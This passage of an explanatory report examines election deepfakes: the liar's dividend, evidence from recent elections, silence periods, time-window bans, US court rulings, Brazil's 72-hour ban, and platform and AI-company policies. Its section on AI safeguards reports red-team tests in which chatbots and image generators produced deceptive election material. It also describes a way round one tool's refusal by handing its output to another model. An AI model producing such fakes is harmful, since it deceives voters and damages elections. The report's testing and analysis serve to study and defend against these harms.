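Deepfakes can also affect an election even if nobody releases one. If voters know that AI can clone a voice, a politician caught on tape can dismiss the real recording as AI-made, an advantage called the liar's dividend. The election-law scholar Nathaniel Persily considers this the main harm of AI-made media, greater than the danger of people being duped, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Late timing helps a lying politician for the same reason it helps a forger, because voters only have to believe the lie until the polls close.

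Experiments give this worry some support. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely flagged the genuine video of Carter as a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged him guilty based on it fell from 90% to 66%. In their third experiment, though, the false warning had no statistically significant effect on perceived guilt or on belief that the video was fake. Marquart, of the University of Copenhagen, ran a panel experiment with 788 people in its second wave. In it, accusations of misinformation or disinformation made an authentic political video less credible. The effect lasted three days and occurred even when the accusation came some time after the video, as it usually does in a real scandal. Milder accusations were more believable than extreme ones. But the video's loss of credibility didn't change participants' policy preferences, and neither study tested whether a denial wins back votes.

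Politicians who dismiss a real recording as fake are not always believed. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him talking with other political figures was AI-generated, although investigations found it to be authentic. Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, analysed 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement and classed 91.4% as distrusting it and 1.9% as trusting it. Many people pointed to insider jokes, local slang and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not produce, and others cited Ardol's reputation. People who reply to a politician on social media are not a representative sample of voters, and Ardol made his claim during a civil war rather than an election. Voice cloning has also improved, which weakens the argument from slang and overlapping voices, so more people might believe a similar denial today.

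### Evidence from recent elections

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly measured how much AI content circulates. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around election day on the 28th. Their detection software classed 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, a word they use for any AI-generated image, including jokes and art. Harmful political deepfakes received 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fakes that resembled news photographs were rarer but drew more views than most other political fakes, which fits the idea that a convincing fake attracts more attention.

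The Canadian figures suggest that the typical AI image in the last days of a campaign reaches few people, but they are weaker evidence about the rare one that spreads widely. The study covered only images, so it would have missed both the Slovak audio and the New Hampshire calls, and it measured views rather than votes.

According to Government Technology, researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute reported in May 2024 that they had found signs of AI interference in 19 of more than 100 national elections since 2023, but no clear sign that results had differed significantly from what polls predicted. Like the Slovak comparison, this one could reveal a large swing but not a small one, because polls routinely miss by a few percentage points.

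Campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. In May, such advertising had appeared effective to political strategists and experts, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The Republicans then suffered heavy losses. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often deepfaked, won the Senate race in Texas, as Javaid notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), for the American broadcaster NPR.

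The losses show that heavy use of AI advertising does not guarantee victory, but the advertisements may still have had an effect. Nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them, and national conditions may have outweighed any advertising. Most of these advertisements were also not last-minute deceptions. PolitiFact describes six from the group Citizens for Sanity, in which a lifelike Talarico makes absurd declarations about feminism and his own whiteness. They mocked him openly and appeared almost six months before the vote, so he had all summer to respond.

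## What laws, election authorities and companies can do in the time left

A response to a last-minute deepfake has to take effect before the polls close. Fines and prison sentences may deter the next forger, but the only things that help during the rebuttal window are taking the fake out of circulation and getting a correction to the people who have seen it. Silence periods, which predate deepfakes, can make it harder to get that correction out.

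### Silence periods

Legislators introduced silence periods to give voters time to reflect and to prevent late attacks that opponents cannot answer. The rules work fairly well on parties and broadcasters, which a regulator can identify and punish, but badly on anonymous accounts. Slovakia's rule restrained Šimečka and the newspapers more than the people spreading the clip.

Ireland used to have a milder rule. From 1997, television and radio stations could not broadcast anything that might influence the vote between 2 p.m. on the day before polling and the close of polls, according to the BBC's *No broadcast moratorium for Irish general elections*. The rule did not cover websites. In a submission to the media regulator, RTÉ (2024) called it "entirely anomalous" that its online service could report a breaking story based on disinformation while the rule restricted its broadcasts.

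The regulator dropped the moratorium on 1 November 2024. An Coimisiún Toghcháin (2024), Ireland's electoral commission, had recommended this because the rule was "open to potential exploitation" now that so much news is online. Its surveys found that 28% of voters in that year's European elections turned their minds to the vote in the 24 hours before polling day. Broadcasters must now take "additional care" instead. MLex's *Broadcasters face stricter rules on election coverage under new Irish guidelines* (2025) reports that the regulator applied the same approach to the 2025 presidential election.

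The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly was removed on the Wednesday of election week, before the old moratorium would have begun, so the reform did not affect the first corrections. The reform would have mattered if the video had appeared on Thursday evening, because RTÉ could have denied the story on air without worrying that the denial might count as influencing the vote.

Abolishing silence periods would free candidates to launch late attacks. A narrower rule could keep the ban on campaigning but let the person accused, election authorities and news organisations reply to a new allegation. Campaigns would no doubt stretch the exemption. A regulator can punish that after the vote, but it cannot make up for a candidate having been barred from replying in the last two days of the campaign.

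### Bans for a set period before the vote

Other laws target the fake itself. A time-window ban forbids deceptive election deepfakes only during a set period around the vote, which limits the restriction on speech to the time when a lie is most dangerous. The periods vary enormously:

| | Period covered | Effect of a label | Main sanction or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019 law) | 30 days before an election | No explicit exception, but the maker must intend to deceive | Up to a year in jail |
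| Minnesota | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and from the start of absentee voting | Legal if the label prevents a reasonable person from being fooled | Usually up to 90 days in jail; candidates for state or local office forfeit it |
| California (AB 2839, struck down) | 120 days before an election, and 60 days after for content that does not depict a candidate | Parody and satire legal with a label | Lawsuits for damages or a court order |
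| South Korea | 90 days before an election | Illegal even with a label | Up to seven years in prison |
| Brazil (2026 rule) | 72 hours before the end of voting to 24 hours after | Illegal even with a label | Immediate removal |

The Texas law covered only video when it passed, so a similar law would not have covered the New Hampshire phone calls. Minnesota's law covers sound recordings too. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, people commit a crime if they spread a deepfake without the depicted person's consent, intend to injure a candidate or influence an election, and know that it is fake or recklessly ignore the possibility. Broadcasters are exempt when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's advertisement.

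Jail terms come long after the vote, but Minnesota also lets prosecutors, the depicted person and any candidate likely to suffer harm ask a court to stop someone who is spreading a deepfake or about to do so. Such an order could take effect before the vote, but only against someone the court can identify. It would not have worked against the hidden Telegram account in Slovakia. It might have stopped Peter Marček, who posted the clip under his own name, if a judge had acted within hours and found that he was at least reckless.

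### Free speech and the argument that rebuttal comes too late

The main American court cases over election deepfake laws began with a video posted in July 2024 by Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies. In it, an AI-generated Kamala Harris says things she never said. Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without the label. Kohls challenged the laws in California and Minnesota, arguing that they punish political speech protected by the First Amendment.

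The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (August 2025) struck down AB 2839, California's law against deceptive election fakes. Because the law restricted political speech according to its content, the state had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Judge John Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found the law far too broad. It punished fakes that were merely "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate, but not those that flattered one. It also allowed anyone who received a fake to sue, even over a repost.

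The state replied in the California Attorney General's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) that the law covered only media that purports to be an authentic record of real events. Its expert added that such fakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract. Judge Mendez instead cited the challengers' evidence that X's Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, and its chatbot Grok were already correcting falsehoods on a large scale. He held that the state had not shown that such alternatives would fail.

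Even when notes are produced at scale, they can't help voters if they appear after the election. The state's argument is strong for the last two or three days of a campaign, but AB 2839 applied for four months, during most of which a candidate has plenty of time to answer a fake. A shorter window would have fitted the argument better, though it would not have resolved the judge's other objections.

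Mendez suggested that California could instead ban demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Such a law would cover procedural fakes like the Irish bulletin, but not persuasive ones like the Slovak conversation. For persuasive fakes, the judge saw existing remedies such as defamation suits, which take far longer than two days. American courts therefore seem most likely to accept a ban on procedural fakes, which officials can already refute in a sentence.

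The same judge had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, earlier that month. It would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Legal Newsline notes that the ruling did not settle the free-speech question. The law would have done little against a very late fake anyway, because it gave platforms up to 72 hours to act after a report, and the Slovak and New Hampshire fakes both appeared less than 72 hours before voting.

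Minnesota's law is still in force, but no court has decided whether it is constitutional. In February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend it, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) explains. The judges held that Kohls could not sue because his labelled parodies are not deepfakes under the law. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled post, could sue, but she had voted for the law and then waited sixteen months before suing.

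Two experts for Minnesota had testified that counter-speech could not adequately answer deepfakes. The judge excluded one expert's declaration because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page that Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute have since updated. X has brought its own challenge. In December 2025 a judge rejected its early attempt to block the law because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Weld's (2025) *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the court to dismiss the amended version, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

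### Brazil's ban for the last 72 hours

Brazil has gone much further in restricting deepfakes. In 2024 its electoral court, which writes and enforces campaign rules, banned them throughout campaigns. It then added a stricter rule for the final days of the October 2026 election. The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) forbids anyone to publish, repost or pay to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. The judge who drafted it said the aim was to exclude unwelcome surprises at the most critical moment.

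The ban covers labelled content too, so a platform only has to determine whether a clip is new, made with AI and about a public figure, not whether it misleads anyone. Platforms must remove violations immediately, on their own initiative or on a court's order, and share liability if they don't. Once the court has ordered an item removed, platforms that know of the decision must also remove near-identical copies without a new order.

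The resolution also addresses the difficulty of proving that a recording with no original is fake. If digital manipulation is too hard for the complainant to prove, a judge may require the person responsible for the content to show how they used AI and that the information is true.

The 72-hour ban covers honest uses of AI, such as an openly labelled cartoon of a candidate, and the burden of proof can fall on someone whose recording is genuine. ARTIGO 19 (2026), a free-expression group, listed both provisions among its reservations. The rules also exempt private messages and closed groups, which is a large gap because fakes are hardest to see and answer there.

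Brazil's rules had other limits during the campaign. In September the electoral court ruled that AI content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real record, and that the general ban applies only to election propaganda (Meio News, *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular*, 2026). Twelve days before the run-off of 25 October, a newly elected state politician posted an unlabelled AI image of a Black woman cleaning up after a left-wing protest. The post drew 2 million views, while the possible fines ranged from $1,000 to $6,000 (Panamerican Dispatch, *How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections*, 2026).

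The 72-hour rule protects candidates and public figures. The woman did not exist, so the rule would not have covered the image even on the eve of the vote. Platforms also deleted accounts featuring "Dona Maria", an invented elderly woman who attacked the governing party, but the creator immediately opened new ones. Neither case tested the 72-hour ban, but both suggest that removal orders are not very effective against someone willing to keep posting.

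### Finding a fake and getting it removed

Phone calls are easier to regulate than posts because callers need a phone company. The FCC ruled in February 2024 that a 1991 law on telephone calls applies to AI-cloned voices, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile phone. The ruling makes it easier to penalise callers and to press carriers to screen their customers. It could not have stopped the fake Biden calls once they had started, because the whole batch took about an hour.

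Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce risks to elections, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act sets no fixed deadline for removing an election deepfake. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires AI companies to mark synthetic output so that software can recognise it, and requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. It set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties, though the Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time to add the marks. A forger will ignore the duty to disclose, so the marks matter more, but they help only if platforms check for them and the forger used a tool that adds them.

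Ireland's experience shows that spotting a fake can be much quicker than removing it. The head of its electoral commission, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that officials had caught the Connolly video "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Yet it stayed up for almost 12 hours. O'Leary was satisfied with the response. The media regulator's chairman said enforcement was up to the European Commission, and the regulator's role was to judge whether platforms had acted appropriately, not to ask for removal. That evaluation was still under way a month after the election.

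The UK Electoral Commission prepared a pilot of deepfake detection software with the Home Office ahead of the May 2026 elections in Scotland and Wales. The software could cut the hours it takes to notice a fake, but the commission cannot order a platform to take one down.

### What platforms do with a late fake

Meta's 2023 policy called for removing AI-altered video that made people appear to say things they had not said. It did not cover audio, so it did not apply to the Slovak clip, which played cloned voices over still photographs. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, criticised the policy in February 2024 and urged the company to include audio. Meta then began labelling AI-made audio, images and video, and from July 2024 it stopped removing content solely because it was manipulated. The newer policy covers fakes like the Slovak clip, but Meta usually labels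 them instead of removing them, and a label undoes only part of the damage. Meta has stricter rules for false information about how to vote and for impersonation.

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users, but keep the fact-checkers elsewhere for now. If a clip like the Slovak one spread in the United States now, users who disagree politically would have to agree on a note before Meta added it to the clip.

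YouTube and TikTok require creators to label realistic AI content and can remove some deceptive fakes. TikTok also forbids AI content that falsely shows a public figure endorsing a political view. X can label or remove deceptive media that could cause serious harm, but relies heavily on Community Notes. None of these rules guarantees a decision within a set number of hours. A candidate's best option is often a direct contact at the company, which a presidential campaign is more likely to have than a local council candidate.

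### What AI companies refuse to make

AI companies can act before a fake exists, so their measures don't depend on having time to rebut it. In October 2026, shortly before the US midterms, ChatGPT began producing cartoon-style pictures instead of realistic ones when users asked for images of election interference or images that might discourage voting. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also describes invisible watermarks in its images and a public tool that checks for them. The tool can show that an image came from OpenAI, but a negative result doesn't show that the image is real, because another company's software may have made it. An image checker also doesn't help with cloned voices.

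The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, tested such safeguards between February and August 2026 and again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six chatbots in the first part of the study refused to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure. But every tool the researchers asked to make deceptive election material produced something convincing, such as a depiction of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box or a fake government memo about millions of ineligible voters.

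Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that four image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of 160 tests. That figure counts successful requests, while the other result counts tools that failed at least once, so the two don't show a trend. The Brennan Center's repeat tests allow some comparison over time. ChatGPT had sometimes produced realistic fakes in response to the election-fraud requests, but by October it consistently drew cartoons. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI, which had refused in April to make a fake executive order on postal voting, now made one with some garbled text.

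Refusals were also easy to get around. When asked for a scene of ballot tampering, the video and image company Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then gave the picture to Gemini, which added the ballots. One company's safeguards therefore protect voters only if its competitors are equally careful, and freely downloadable models can run without any safeguards.

The researchers also showed the chatbots the fakes and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots answered wrongly, sometimes about images they had made themselves. They failed again in a follow-up after a California law began requiring AI companies to offer free detection tools. Specialist software may do better, but a voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious clip on the eve of an election could easily be told that a fake is authentic.

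### Answering the fake and warning voters in advance

Courts and platforms cannot be relied on to act within hours, so the quickest response is usually a public denial. It can come before anyone proves who made the fake or how, as the early statements in New Hampshire and Slovakia showed. When only the accused can deny the recording, campaigns can strengthen the denial with details that others can check, such as where the candidate was at the time. Newsrooms can publish what they have verified so far and add the technical analysis later.

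A correction about voting procedure helps only if voters can find it. ChatGPT now shows American users polling places and deadlines compiled with state and local officials. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research in which AI systems answered most questions about when, where and how to vote correctly 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish. That is still a lot of wrong answers, and only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Bode and Groome also report a sizable communication gap between AI companies and election officials, which would be a serious problem the night before a vote.

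Officials can also prepare voters before any fake appears. In experiments in the United States and Brazil, John Carey and colleagues found that giving people accurate information about election safeguards beforehand increased their confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud (*Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, 2025). This supports explaining how voting works before an election, but a fake private conversation is harder to prepare for because officials can't predict what it will contain.

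General warnings about deepfakes can backfire. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski and colleagues found that warnings did not help people tell real political videos from fake ones, but made them more likely to think real videos were fake. That would help a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. A more specific message avoids much of this risk. A week before the election, officials can tell voters where they would announce any change to it, so that voters have reason to doubt a video that appears elsewhere and says the election is cancelled.
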